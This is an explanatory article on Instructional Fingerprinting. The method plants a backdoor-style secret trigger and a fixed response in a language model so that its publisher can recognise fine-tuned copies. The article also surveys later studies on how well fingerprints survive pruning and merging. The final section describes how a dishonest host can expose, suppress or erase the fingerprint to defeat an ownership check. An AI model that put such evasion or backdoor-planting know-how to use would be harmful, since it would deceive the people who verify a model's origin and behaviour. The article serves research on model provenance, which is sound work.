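# Instructional Fingerprinting of Large Language Models

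## What is Instructional Fingerprinting, and how is a fingerprint planted and checked?

Instructional Fingerprinting is a method for recognising copies of a large language model after other people have altered them. Before releasing a model, its publisher trains it to give one fixed answer to a few secret, nonsensical instructions. If someone later presents a suspect model as their own work, the publisher sends it the same instructions and checks for the same answer. Xu, Wang and colleagues introduced the method in *Instructional Fingerprinting of Large Language Models*, presented at the 2024 conference of the North American Chapter of the Association for Computational Linguistics (NAACL). They called their work a pilot study and tested the method on eleven models from 2023 or earlier, the largest with 13 billion parameters.

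### The ownership problem

Training a large language model from scratch is expensive. Meta trained its first LLaMA on 2,048 A100 graphics processors for 23 days. Many developers still let anyone download their models' weights, the numbers that training produces, under a licence. Some licences permit only research, and others restrict derivative models. A user can evade these terms by fine-tuning the model, which means training it further on new data, and releasing the result under a new name. Fine-tuning changes both the weights and the behaviour, so the model's origin is no longer obvious.

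In 2024 a team released Llama3-V, a model derived from another group's MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5 without proper attribution, and withdrew it after public scrutiny, as Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025) recount in *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models*. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a survey of ways to audit model copyright, credit technical comparison of the models with exposing the copying. They also mention that several studies have suggested that Pangu-Pro-MoE may build on Qwen-2.5, though this remains a suspicion.

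How a publisher can investigate a suspect model depends on the access given by the host, the party running the model. White-box access includes the model's weights, while black-box access only lets the publisher send prompts and read the answers, usually through an online interface (API).

Given the weights, the obvious test is to measure how far they lie from the original's. A fine-tuned copy ought to sit close to its parent, and an unrelated model far away. Xu and colleagues tried this with LLaMA2 7B and 14 other models of the same architecture and size. For each one they computed the L2 distance, the ordinary straight-line distance between two lists of numbers, and averaged it over the layers. Four of the results show the trouble:

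| Model | Derived from LLaMA2? | Average weight distance from LLaMA2 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Nous-Hermes-llama-2-7b | Yes | 1.53 |
| xgen-7b-4k-base | No | 115 |
| Amber | No | 145 |
| llemma_7b | Yes | 189 |

Llemma is further from LLaMA2 than either of the unrelated models, even though it is descended from LLaMA2. How far a descendant drifts depends on the data and training method, which the original model's publisher doesn't control.

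However, a cut-off at 100 would still sort 13 of the 14 models correctly, missing only Llemma. Distances between activations, the intermediate values a model computes while reading a text, did worse. They placed the first LLaMA, which is not a LLaMA2 derivative, closer to LLaMA2 than four real derivatives. More refined comparisons of weights have since succeeded, which undermines the claim that weights are not comparable. HuRef, a method that combines weight matrices into quantities that stay the same when the parameters are reordered, reached an AUC of 0.994 in the benchmark that Shao and colleagues built from 149 model instances. (AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen derivative scores higher than a randomly chosen unrelated model; guessing would give 0.5.)

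The simpler objection, that a dishonest host may never show the weights, has held up. In the same benchmark, the best of four black-box methods that look for traits a model already has scored an AUC of 0.712. A publisher who expects to have only API access to a suspect model therefore has a reason to put something recognisable into the model before releasing it.

### From backdoors to fingerprints

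The fingerprint is a backdoor, a response the model is trained to give only when the input contains a particular trigger. Attackers plant backdoors by "poisoning" training data with examples that pair the trigger with the response they want. A publisher can do the same to their own model and use the response as a mark of origin.

Gu, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Watermarking Pre-trained Language Models with Backdooring*, had already done this with BERT, an encoder model that turns text into vectors for tasks such as classification and does not write text. They inserted a trigger, either a rare string such as "cf" or an odd combination of common words such as "green idea nose", into training sentences and gave all those sentences the same label. A sentiment classifier built on the marked encoder would then label any review containing the trigger as positive. For the word combination, they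 added counterexamples containing only part of it, so that "green idea" alone would have no effect. The method's weakness was that the publisher had to know in advance which tasks users would pursue and find a similar dataset for each.

In *PLMmark*, Li, Cheng and colleagues (2023) trained the mark on the encoder's summary vector for a text, so that each task did not need its own mark. They reported that the mark carried over to every downstream classification task. According to Xu and colleagues, however, checking it required the user's own dataset, which someone hiding a model's origin has little reason to share.

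Both recipes also required a lot of training. For a common set of film-review sentences, Xu and colleagues estimated that the first would need 14,000 training examples and the second 210,000, taking about 233 and 3,500 minutes on a large model. These figures are extrapolations because neither team had published code. Both times correspond to the new method's rate of 60 examples a minute.

Against this background Xu and colleagues set out six criteria for a usable fingerprint:

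- Harmlessness: the model performs its ordinary tasks as well as before.
- Effectiveness: before release, the secret instructions produce the set answer.
- Persistence: they still produce it after someone fine-tunes the model on data unknown to the publisher.
- Efficiency: planting the fingerprint takes little data and little training.
- Reliability: the method gives publishers little scope to claim models that do not descend from theirs.
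- Robustness: similar inputs do not set off the answer, and the fingerprint withstands different fine-tuning techniques, including LoRA, which trains small add-on matrices and leaves the original weights alone.

*Instructional Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* marks reliability as unexplored in both earlier papers in its comparison. This seems to conflict with the abstract of *PLMmark*, where Li and colleagues describe a double verification step meant to make ownership claims unforgeable.

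Researchers disagree about what "fingerprint" means. Xu and colleagues use "watermark" only for marks in a model's output, which help to answer whether an AI wrote a text or whether someone trained a rival model on an API's answers. They use "fingerprint" for the question of whether one model is a fine-tuned version of another, and complain that Gu's team misapplied "watermark". Shao and colleagues define a fingerprint as a trait that the auditor extracts from an unmodified model, so they count anything planted as a watermark, including Instructional Fingerprinting. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Identity Technologies for LLMs*, agree with Shao's team and cite Instructional Fingerprinting as an example of the confusion, since the same trigger-and-response mechanism is called "backdoor watermarking" in another paper. Xu, Yue and colleagues call everything fingerprinting, which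 they divide into "intrinsic" and "invasive" kinds.

Planting a fingerprint changes the model's weights and must be done before release, so it cannot help a publisher that has already released a model without one.

### Making the keys

A fingerprint consists of pairs (x, y). The fingerprint key x is the secret instruction, and the fingerprint response y is the predetermined answer, which the paper calls the "decryption". Most experiments use ten keys and a single response.

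The code that Xu and colleagues published builds each key from a pool of three kinds of short strings: phrases in classical Chinese, Pokémon names in Japanese, and random tokens from LLaMA's vocabulary. Tokens are the words and word fragments into which a language model divides text. For each key, the code draws between 8 and 15 strings from the pool, joins them and shuffles the characters. The result, called the "secret", is a meaningless mix of Chinese, Japanese, Latin and Cyrillic characters. The code then appends the word FINGERPRINT as a minimal instruction. All ten keys have the same response, ハリネズミ, the Japanese word for hedgehog. The publisher may make the response public but keeps the keys private.

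Ordinary users will not type a nonsense key by accident, and a user who wants to remove the fingerprint will have difficulty guessing it, though this does not settle how well the secret holds against a determined host. The key's individual tokens are not especially rare. Tokenisers often split Chinese characters into smaller pieces, and Xu and colleagues found those pieces in at least some of the datasets they later used for fine-tuning. Further training can therefore change how the model handles parts of a key, but the training data is very unlikely to contain the whole sequence.

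Xu and colleagues phrased the trigger as an instruction partly because, in preliminary tests, generative models had trouble retaining short triggers like "cf" through fine-tuning. They suspected that a few tokens give the model too little to attach a response to. They also knew that a small number of instruction examples can change a model's behaviour across many tasks, and that earlier work had found backdoors in instruction form resistant to further training. These were reasons to try the format, but their paper doesn't explain why models retain such examples so well.

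### Training the model on them

Training on the ten nonsensical examples alone could push a model towards producing nonsense in general, so the publisher adds five ordinary examples for each key, making 60 examples in all. The ordinary examples come from Flan, a public collection of instructions with sensible answers. Training LLaMA2 13B on all 60 took less than a minute on one A100 GPU. A fingerprint with a single key needs only six examples. Xu and colleagues kept the five-to-one ratio for simplicity and say that another ratio might work better.

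The fingerprint examples come in two formats. In the Simple Template, the input is just the secret and the word FINGERPRINT, and the output is ハリネズミ (Japanese for "hedgehog"). The Dialogue Template presents the same material as a chat. An opening line describes a helpful assistant, the user asks it to decrypt the secret and hints that this is a FINGERPRINT message, and the assistant replies that, based on its fingerprint, the message is ハリネズミ. The ordinary examples for this template come from a different instruction set, Evol-Instruct V2, which suits the dialogue format better.

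The chat wrapping makes the target text less improbable to the model. Training reduces the loss, a measure of how improbable the model finds the text it should produce. Examples in the Simple Template often began with a loss above 3, and those in the Dialogue Template began around 1. With the usual natural logarithm, losses of 3 and 1 correspond to typical probabilities of about 5% and 37% for the correct next token. A model that starts with a lower loss needs less forcing to produce the target, and Xu and colleagues blame such forcing for damage to other abilities. One sentence in the published version describes the Simple Template as the better choice for models behind an API, but the caption of the accompanying figure and the longer preprint favour the Dialogue Template.

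A second choice concerns which part of the example the model has to learn. Training on the whole text maximises the joint probability p(x, y), and training on the response alone maximises the conditional probability p(y | x). The two differ by one term:

log p(x, y) = log p(x) + log p(y | x)

The extra term, log p(x), measures how well the model predicts the key itself. The key is a random scramble and is typically far longer than its one-word response, so much of the training on the whole text goes toward predicting noise. In exploratory tests on LLaMA2 7B, training without this term consistently did less harm to the model and also helped the fingerprint last.

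Xu and colleagues offer a likely reason for the second effect. Predicting the key means predicting each of its tokens from the ones before it. The key's first few tokens can appear in other people's training data with different continuations, which overwrite what the model has learned. The response depends on the entire key, which hardly ever appears in that data. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it separately.

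### Three variants and the F-Adapter

It remains to decide which parameters the training may change. Here the structure of the model matters. Its first component, the embedding table, holds one vector for each token in the vocabulary; the later layers process these vectors and predict the next token. Xu and colleagues compared three ways of dividing the work:

| Variant | What the training changes | Access needed for the check |
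|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning (IF-SFT) | All of the model's parameters | Black-box |
| Embedding-only (IF-emb) | The embedding table | Black-box |
| Adapter (IF-adapter) | The embedding table and a private add-on, the F-Adapter | White-box |

IF-SFT is the most direct method, but with the Simple Template it overfitted the nonsense and hurt the model's performance, so the choice of template and training target matters a lot for it. IF-emb was meant to disturb the model less by training only the embeddings. It was worse than IF-SFT at both storing the pairs and limiting the disturbance, because the embeddings alone had trouble storing the pairs, and storing them distorted the embedding table.

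The adapter variant relieves the table by giving the training somewhere else to put its changes. The F-Adapter is a small linear map on the embeddings. If E is the matrix of embeddings for the input's tokens, with one row of d numbers per token, the adapter replaces it with

E + E·A·B

where A is a matrix of d rows and d′ columns, B has d′ rows and d columns, and the inner size d′ is much smaller than d. Each token's vector keeps its original value and receives a correction, which the adapter computes by squeezing the vector down to d′ numbers and expanding it again.

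The adapter is small because it squeezes each embedding down to a smaller inner size. In LLaMA2 7B, each embedding has d = 4,096 numbers. With an inner size of 16, chosen here only for illustration, A and B each hold 4,096 × 16 = 65,536 numbers, or 131,072 together. An unrestricted map from 4,096 numbers to 4,096 would hold almost 16.8 million. The embedding table, with 32,000 tokens, holds 32,000 × 4,096 = 131,072,000 numbers, exactly a thousand times as many as the adapter.

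To plant the fingerprint, the publisher attaches the adapter, freezes all the layers after the embeddings, and trains the embeddings and adapter together until the keys produce the response. The publisher then detaches the adapter, keeps it private, and releases the model with a slightly altered embedding table and the original later layers. The released model gives the response to a correct key only when the adapter is reattached.

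### Checking a suspect model

Suppose now that someone has fine-tuned the published model into a user model. For IF-SFT and IF-emb, the check is a matter of asking. Writing M_U for the user model and x₁ to xₙ for the keys, the rule is

M_U(xᵢ) = y for every i from 1 to n.

The publisher sends each key to the model and checks whether it responds with ハリネズミ. Xu and colleagues call the share of keys that produce this response the fingerprint success rate (FSR). FSR-pre is the rate before release, and FSR-post is the rate after someone else's fine-tuning. A publisher can set any threshold for claiming a match, and Xu and colleagues normally used 100%.

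By default they ran the models at temperature 0, where the model always picks the most probable next token and so gives the same answer every time. They also tested a temperature of 0.7, because a host may fix a higher temperature on an API. Higher temperatures make the answers vary by chance, so they repeated each set of prompts ten times.

The adapter variant needs a more elaborate procedure, because the publisher does not question the suspect model as it stands. The publisher takes the embedding table out of the suspect, applies the private adapter to it, and places the result beneath the later layers of the publisher's own model. With E_U for the suspect's embeddings and N for the publisher's later layers, the rule becomes

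M(E_U + E_U·A·B, N)(xᵢ) = y for every i from 1 to n.

Heavy fine-tuning can change the later layers a lot, which would add noise to a direct test. Restoring the publisher's own layers removes that noise. Only changes to the embeddings can then disturb the fingerprint, and Xu and colleagues expect these to matter little for a sequence as unusual as the key.

Because of this substitution, the check succeeds automatically if the user leaves the embedding table unchanged, whatever they did to the rest of the model. The assembled model is then identical to the one the publisher had at the end of planting. This applies to the many users who fine-tune with LoRA on the attention layers, which doesn't change the embedding table. That table, the only part of the user's model being checked, holds about 2% of the parameters in a model the size of LLaMA2 7B.

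It also means the publisher cannot run the adapter check through an API, since prompting a model does not reveal its embedding table. The host has to release the weights or hand them over. Xu and colleagues recommend IF-SFT or IF-emb when a host is likely to offer only an API, and suggest that a cautious publisher might plant both kinds of fingerprint in the same model.

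## Does the fingerprint survive changes to the model, and does it harm performance?

In the original experiments, the adapter variant survived all the fine-tuning, and the full fine-tuning variant came close with a better template. In later tests, the full fine-tuning variant usually withstood light pruning but often disappeared when someone merged the model with another. It did little harm to average benchmark scores, though two other teams measured losses in arithmetic.

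### Fine-tuning

*Instructional Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* tests whether fingerprints survive when a dishonest user fine-tunes the model. Xu and colleagues planted fingerprints in ten decoder models, which write text one token at a time, and in mT5, which has a separate component for reading the input. They then fine-tuned ten of the eleven models separately on each of five instruction datasets: Alpaca and Alpaca-GPT4, with 52,000 examples each, and ShareGPT, NI v2 and Dolly 2, with 15,000 each. They trained the eleventh, Vicuna, only on 73,000 ShareGPT conversations. This produced 51 user models. Each run went through its data three times, so each model saw between 45,000 and 219,000 examples after learning its fingerprint.

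With the Simple Template, the success rates after this fine-tuning (FSR-post) were:

| What the publisher planted | FSR-post, ten decoder models | FSR-post, mT5 |
|---|---|---|
| Adapter variant | 100% | 100% |
| Full fine-tuning variant | 32–44% | 78% |
| Embedding-only variant | 40–48% | 76% |
| The word FINGERPRINT alone as key | 32–40% | 38% |
| "green idea nose" as trigger | 14–30% | 32% |
| "I watched this 3D movie" as trigger | 14–30% | 24% |
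| "cf" as trigger | 0% | 6% |

The last four rows are for full fine-tuning. Each model's score, except Vicuna's, is an average over five user models. If the average is 44%, at most two of the five can have answered every key, so the full fine-tuning variant would usually have failed the 100% threshold that Xu and colleagues normally used.

The scrambled secret also made little difference to that variant, since the word FINGERPRINT alone did almost as well as the full key. It mattered more with the adapter, where the word alone scored 68–78% on the decoder models and the full key scored 100%.

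The adapter variant's perfect record comes from a check that examines only the suspect's embedding table, so these experiments don't measure how much of the fingerprint would remain in the user model as a whole.

Xu and colleagues also tried planting a single key in LLaMA2 7B. The adapter variant passed on all five datasets. The word FINGERPRINT, planted with the same adapter, survived only on NI v2 and Dolly 2, and "green idea nose" survived on none. Two new sets of random secrets kept 100% with the adapter, and replacing the secrets with their MD5 codes (fixed-length strings of letters and digits) kept 92%. When they planted three fingerprints in LLaMA2 7B one after another, all three still worked in each of three user models.

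### Repairing the full fine-tuning variant

A publisher who can only reach a suspect model through an API can't use the adapter, so the weak results for full fine-tuning were a serious problem. To address this, Xu and colleagues switched to the chat-like Dialogue Template and trained the model only on the response, instead of on both the random key and the response. They tested four models (LLaMA2 7B and 13B, Mistral 7B and Amber 7B) on three datasets each.

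Eleven of the 12 user models gave the fingerprint response to every key. The twelfth, Amber fine-tuned on Alpaca-GPT4, did so for 75% of the keys. The average is 97.9%, so the "0% erasure" in the paper's comparison with earlier methods is slightly too strong. Ten keys can't produce a rate of 75%, so this experiment probably used eight, and Amber failed on two.

Those results are for temperature 0. At a temperature of 0.7, with ten repetitions, the averages ranged from 87.5% to 100%, and seven of the 12 user models stayed at 100%. All the averages were significantly above 75% in a statistical test, but some of these models would miss the 100% threshold on an ordinary run, so a publisher checking an API would need to lower the threshold or repeat the questions. Amber's weak case rose to 87.5% with sampling, presumably because the response was sometimes the model's second most likely output.

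The team also fine-tuned the models with LoRA and with LLaMA-Adapter, a similar method that trains small additions to the attention layers. The repaired variant scored 100% with both, even though the additions change how the user model answers. The same test would be uninformative for the adapter variant, which passes automatically because neither method changes the embedding table.

LoRA was less suitable for planting the fingerprint. In exploratory tests on LLaMA2 7B, planting it with LoRA did less harm to performance on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings for short passages, but later fine-tuning erased the fingerprint more easily.

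Two other teams have since fine-tuned models carrying the full fine-tuning variant, with very different results. In *MEraser*, a paper about removing fingerprints, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025) first tried ordinary fine-tuning as a baseline. They used the original team's released LLaMA2 7B, which was fingerprinted with the Dialogue Template. Its fingerprint success rate stayed at 100% whether they trained it on 300 examples or 6,000. These datasets are small compared with those the original team used, so the result adds little evidence that the fingerprint persists.

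In *MergePrint*, Yamabe, Waseda and colleagues (2024) planted the fingerprint in WizardMath, a version of LLaMA2 7B trained for mathematics. After three passes of training on the 52,000 Alpaca examples, only 34% of the model's answers matched the fingerprint.

The template probably explains much of the gap. Yamabe and colleagues don't name the one they used, but they counted an answer only if it began with the Japanese word for hedgehog. Answers in the Dialogue Template begin "Based on my fingerprint", so they would fail even in an untouched model. Their fingerprint passed at 100% in other tests, which suggests they used the Simple Template. The 34% is within the range the original team found for that template. They also sampled at a temperature of 0.7, which may have lowered the score further.

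### Quantisation and pruning

People who run models often shrink them to save memory. Quantisation stores the weights at lower precision, and pruning removes some of them. Neither requires knowledge of the fingerprint.

In tests by Yamabe and colleagues, the fingerprint's success rate stayed at 100% after quantisation to 8 bits and after pruning up to 40% of the weights, smallest first. It fell to 83% when they pruned half the weights and to zero at 60%. Pruning at random erased fingerprints sooner, but it also damages the model more because it removes important weights as often as unimportant ones.

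Zhang and colleagues tried four kinds of pruning on the released LLaMA2 model:

| How they chose what to remove | Share removed | FSR | Perplexity (4.80 before pruning) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest weights, by sum of sizes (L1) | 5% | 87.5% | 8.43 |
| Smallest weights, by sum of squares (L2) | 5% | 100% | 7.65 |
| Least estimated effect on the loss (Taylor) | 20% | 100% | 5.60 |
| At random | 20% | 50% | 5.84 |

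Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, so lower is better. Random pruning removed half the fingerprint while raising perplexity fairly modestly. A publisher who requires all eight fingerprint answers to be correct would then fail to identify the model, although four correct answers out of eight to nonsensical questions would still be hard to attribute to chance.

### Merging

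Model merging combines the weights of two or more models without further training. It takes minutes, and someone can use it to add another model's skills to a stolen one. The simplest method, Task Arithmetic, adds up each model's changes from their common ancestor. With two models it gives

merged = base + α · (fingerprinted − base) + (1 − α) · (other − base)

where α is the fingerprinted model's share. At a share of 50%, the weight changes that carry the fingerprint are half their original size, and the other model's changes are mixed in with them.

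Cong, He and colleagues (2024) planted the fingerprint in LLaMA2 7B Chat, merged that model with an unmarked WizardMath, and reported in *Have You Merged My Model?* that the fingerprint survived. A year later, Zhang and colleagues merged the released fingerprinted LLaMA2 model with WizardMath and found no trace of the fingerprint. Yamabe and colleagues put the fingerprint in WizardMath, merged it with LLaMA2 7B Chat, and found that the fingerprint nearly vanished when WizardMath made up 50% or less of the merged model.

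| Test | Model carrying the fingerprint | Method | 40% share | 50% share | 60% share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cong and colleagues | LLaMA2 7B Chat | Task Arithmetic | 37.5% | 75% | 100% |
| Cong and colleagues | LLaMA2 7B Chat | TIES | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Zhang and colleagues | LLaMA2 7B | Task Arithmetic | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Yamabe and colleagues | WizardMath 7B | Task Arithmetic | near 0% | about 6% | not stated |

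Part of the disagreement arises because Cong and colleagues based their conclusion only on "high-quality" merges, which kept at least 70% of both the chat model's rate of refusing harmful requests and WizardMath's score in mathematics. With Task Arithmetic, they too found no trace of the fingerprint at shares of 10% to 30%, but no Task Arithmetic merge at shares from 10% to 80% met that standard, although one missed it by a single maths question out of 50. The merges that met it used TIES.

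TIES first discards the smaller changes in each model. Where the remaining changes would move a weight in opposite directions, it keeps only those in the dominant direction and averages them. A fingerprint change that no other change opposes may therefore keep its full size, which would explain why Cong and colleagues still got 50% of the responses at a share of only 10%. Zhang and colleagues didn't test TIES, so their zeros don't contradict those results.

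The merging method doesn't fully explain the different results. At equal shares under Task Arithmetic, one team found a 75% match rate and another found no matches. Yamabe and colleagues also tested TIES, and the fingerprint nearly disappeared there too. The teams used different host models and planted the fingerprint in separate training runs. Cong and colleagues also counted a match if the response appeared anywhere in an answer, while Yamabe and colleagues required it at the start. Nobody has varied these factors one at a time. Until someone does, a publisher can't rely on the fingerprint surviving a merge, particularly if their model has half the weight or less.

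No team tested the adapter variant on merged models. Merging usually changes the embedding table too, so the variant's success with LoRA doesn't show that it would survive merging.

MergePrint is an attempt to solve the problem by training for it. The publisher, whose model is itself a fine-tuned version of some public base model, simulates a merge in which their own model has a share of only 10%:

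simulated = base + 0.1 · (publisher's model − base)

They then adjust their own model until this diluted version gives the response. They first search for a key that already makes the response fairly likely, so the weights need to change less. The search also penalises keys that work on the base model, since those could match models that aren't the publisher's.

Yamabe and colleagues report that this fingerprint remained detectable at a 10% share and in most merges of up to seven models, though one TIES merge erased it. It also stayed at 100% after the Alpaca training that left Instructional Fingerprinting at 34%. They compared their own method with their own implementation of a competing one, but the results suggest that the weakness comes from how the publisher trains the fingerprint, and that merging doesn't have to destroy a trained-in response.

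### Ordinary performance

A fingerprint that lasts is of little use if it spoils the model. Xu and colleagues compared scores before and after planting on about two dozen standard tasks, with zero, one or five worked examples in the prompt. These are the averages for LLaMA2 7B:

| Worked examples in prompt | Original model | Adapter variant | Repaired full fine-tuning variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 52.73 | 52.73 | 53.40 |
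| 1 | 55.60 | 55.60 | 57.19 |
| 5 | 56.84 | 56.84 | 58.09 |

The adapter variant did very little harm to performance. Across the ten decoder models, no average score fell by more than 0.24 points. In LLaMA2 7B, LLaMA2 13B and Vicuna, every task score stayed the same to two decimal places. The embedding tables in those models must have hardly changed, which would mean the private adapter held almost all of the fingerprint.

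The repaired full fine-tuning variant raised the average score in all four models tested. Xu and colleagues suggest that the ordinary instruction examples mixed in with the fingerprint made the models better at following instructions. If so, those gains could hide harm from the fingerprint itself. A comparison with a model trained on the ordinary examples alone would be fairer, but they didn't report one.

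Some individual scores also changed a lot in both directions, which the averages don't show. In LLaMA2 7B with five worked examples, the score on MultiRC, a reading test, fell from 49.71 to 43.30. On WSC, which tests what a pronoun refers to, it rose from 49.04 to 59.62. WSC has only 104 questions, so the rise amounts to 11 more correct answers. The MultiRC fall is harder to attribute to chance, because the test is much larger and the five-example score fell in all four models. But MultiRC asks whether a proposed answer is right or wrong, and LLaMA2 was already wrong more than half the time. The score may have dropped because the model gave one of the two answers more often, not because it understood less.

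In nearly all of these tasks, the model chooses between given answers or supplies a missing word, so they don't measure whether it has become worse at long answers, multi-step reasoning or conversation. Yamabe and colleagues included GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems that the model must work through in writing. After full fine-tuning with the fingerprint, WizardMath's score fell from 41.32 to 37.83 and LLaMA2 7B Chat's from 22.37 to 18.20. Scores on their other nine tasks mostly changed by less than two points. The losses may be specific to the Simple Template, which the original team already knew to be harmful.

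Cong and colleagues also found a drop, from 18% to 14% on GSM8K, and refusals of harmful requests fell from 78% to 74%. They used only 50 questions for each test, so each change is a difference of two answers.

### Responses to the wrong keys

Standard benchmarks also contain nothing that looks like a fingerprint key, so they can't show whether a model gives the secret response too readily. Cai, Yu and colleagues (2024) tested this in *UTF* while comparing the full fine-tuning variant with their own method. They gave each fingerprinted model 500 random token sequences in the same form as real keys and measured the percentage that did not trigger the fingerprint response, which would ideally be 100%.

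| Model | Silent: Instructional Fingerprinting | Silent: UTF | Planting time: Instructional Fingerprinting | Planting time: UTF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2 7B Chat | 34.4% | 94.4% | 25 min | 6 min |
| Vicuna 7B | 16.6% | 97.2% | 30 min | 6 min |
| AmberChat | 75.2% | 100% | 40 min | 15 min |
| Gemma 7B | 100% | 100% | 50 min | 26 min |

Vicuna thus gave the hedgehog answer to more than four in five wrong keys. Cai and colleagues attribute this to the chat wording around the secret, which is the same in every key, so a model can learn to treat it as the trigger. Their own method became less reliable on LLaMA2, AmberChat and Gemma when they added such wording, which supports the explanation. The Gemma result shows that the problem doesn't always arise, but the Dialogue Template wording that helps the fingerprint last can also make it less specific.

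UTF avoids the wrapper by building both key and response from under-trained tokens, which are in the model's vocabulary but rarely appeared in its training data. The model has few associations with these tokens, so adding one should affect its other behavior little, and other people's fine-tuning data is unlikely to contain them. The publisher trains on a single key-response pair with no ordinary examples, which explains some of the time saved. The planting times for Instructional Fingerprinting are still far longer than the original team's figure of under a minute for a 13-billion-parameter model, so the two set-ups must have differed considerably.

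Cai and colleagues report that their fingerprint, UTF, survived fine-tuning on four datasets, the largest with 200,000 examples. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, UTF dropped to 75% after 300 examples and to about 3% after 6,000, while Instructional Fingerprinting stayed at 100% on the same data. But Zhang and colleagues planted UTF with LoRA and used a fully fine-tuned model for Instructional Fingerprinting. The original Instructional Fingerprinting team found that fingerprints planted with LoRA are easier to erase, so the planting method may account for much of the difference.

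## Can someone who holds the model find, block or erase the fingerprint?

For the full fine-tuning variant, the answer is mostly yes. Researchers have exposed the fingerprint's response, blocked the fingerprint at the interface and erased it from the weights, but they have not recovered its secret keys. None of the later teams tested the adapter variant.

### Guessing a key

A host can look for the fingerprint by sending the model inputs that resemble a key. *Instructional Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* tests this with wrong secrets drawn from the same mixture of scripts as the real ones. In the adapter variant, the right keys don't produce the response from a published model or a user model unless the publisher attaches the private adapter, so it is less impressive that no wrong key did either. With the adapter attached, 9.2% of the wrong keys worked, but a host can't run that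 test.

The full fine-tuning variant has to respond through an ordinary interface, so guessing is a more serious threat. With the Dialogue Template, ordinary instructions never triggered the fingerprint response in any of the 12 user models, but wrong keys sometimes did. After fine-tuning on ShareGPT, LLaMA2 7B and 13B each gave the response to 0.9% of wrong keys. After fine-tuning on Dolly, the rates were 19.6% for 7B and 35.7% for 13B. Wrong keys never triggered the response in Mistral or Amber.

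Xu and colleagues call this a security trade-off and argue that a host is still unlikely to guess a random secret. But the host doesn't need the exact secret, because it can learn what to block from any input that draws out the response, and the wording around the secret is public. If 35.7% of wrong keys draw out the response, five independent guesses would have an 89% chance of doing so at least once. Vicuna, which responded to more than four in five wrong keys in Cai and colleagues' tests, would usually produce it on the first try.

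### Exposing the response

Xu and colleagues also checked whether a fingerprinted model might produce the fingerprint response, a Japanese word, unprompted. They generated 2,000 texts from each of four models, giving each model only the start-of-text marker. The word appeared in just one text, from LLaMA2 7B. That text explained what the word means, so the word's appearance may only reflect ordinary knowledge of it.

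Hoscilowicz, Popiolek and colleagues (2024) showed in *Large Language Models as Carriers of Hidden Messages* that this test was too weak. Once a memorised response has begun, the model gives the remaining tokens abnormally high probabilities. But free generation rarely starts the response, because few texts begin with its first token. The team therefore started the model from each token in its vocabulary in turn and looked for continuations with suspiciously high probabilities. They called this Unconditional Token Forcing (UTF; Cai and colleagues use the same abbreviation for an unrelated fingerprint made from under-trained tokens). Searching the whole vocabulary took an hour and a half on one A100 GPU.

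The search exposed the response to some degree in all six fingerprinted models that Xu's team had released. Two of them repeated the word for hedgehog endlessly, which is hard to miss. Three others gave it abnormally high probabilities and followed it with random words, and the last gave it high probabilities without repeating it. The evidence from those four is weaker because the researchers already knew which word they were looking for. A host who didn't know would have to pick it out of a list of candidates, and on LLaMA2 7B most of the high-probability sequences were remnants of ordinary training data, such as snippets of JavaScript.

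The search also needs control over the model's raw input. Typing the first token into an ordinary chat window revealed nothing. This protects the fingerprint from curious users, but not from someone hosting the model, who controls the raw input.

Hoscilowicz and colleagues could not recover the keys, even when they prompted the model with a key's first token. They suggest that the training makes the response more probable but hardly changes the probability of the key. This is consistent with how Xu's team trained the repaired variant, using only the response, though they did so for other reasons.

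The harm from Unconditional Token Forcing depends on whether the response was meant to be secret, and the original paper is inconsistent about that. It defines the response as public, but calls it "private information" when testing for leaks. If the response is public, Unconditional Token Forcing reveals nothing the publisher meant to hide. The keys stay secret either way, but a host who knows the response can defeat a black-box check without them by deleting the response from the service's output. Few users would notice, because the response is the Japanese word for hedgehog. A publisher who expects a dishonest host should therefore keep the response secret too.

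Using one response for all ten keys makes the fingerprint more vulnerable. When Zhang and colleagues used token forcing against fingerprints in LLaMA2 7B, the success rate of Instructional Fingerprinting fell from 100% to 0%. The rate for Chain & Hash, a method by Russinovich and Salem (2024) that gives each key its own response, fell only to 90%.

As a defence, Hoscilowicz and colleagues propose extra training that makes the response's opening tokens lead to different text unless the key came first. One version keeps these tokens out of both the 100 most likely and the 100 least likely continuations, because a suspiciously low probability would also be a clue. They tested it on TinyLlama with hidden messages of their own, and no known method could extract them. The model's HellaSwag score fell from 60.48 to 55.08, but hiding a message without the defence lowered it further, to 52.64. The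 defence makes the response harder to find in advance, but it doesn't stop a host from interfering when the publisher sends a real key.

### Suppressing the response

A host can interfere at that point without knowing the key or the response. In *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?*, Nasery, Contente and colleagues (2025) rebuilt Instructional Fingerprinting on Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models of roughly 1 billion and 8 billion parameters. They then acted as a host who knows how the method works and controls the model's output.

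One attack exploits the publisher's reliance on an exact match. If the publisher checks for the full sentence, beginning "Based on my fingerprint", the host only has to steer the model away from its most likely first token. This blocked every key. When the publisher instead looked for the secret word anywhere in the answer, the same change blocked about half the keys on a Llama model and almost 70% on a Qwen model.

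The rebuilt version's safeguard against wrong keys helped the attack. Its training included examples that answer wrong keys with an apology for the message being random. When the host ruled out the model's first choice, the model's second choice was often the start of that apology. Stronger suppression blocked every key even under the lenient check. It lowered the model's performance by less than 5% in relative terms on four benchmarks, which covered following instructions, mathematics, difficult science questions and trivia.

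The model's confidence is much higher for a memorised response than for an ordinary answer, so the host can leave most answers alone and intervene only where confidence is unusually high.

A publisher might therefore train the fingerprint less heavily. Nasery and colleagues argue that later fine-tuning more easily erases fingerprints the model produces with less confidence. They base this on an experiment in an earlier paper by some of the same researchers, and their own results are inconclusive. FPEdit, a method that plants short key-response pairs by editing particular layers, makes the model less confident in the response. Suppression still blocked about 90% of its keys, but reduced performance by about 10%. Lower confidence therefore helped somewhat against suppression, though they didn't test whether FPEdit's fingerprints fade sooner.

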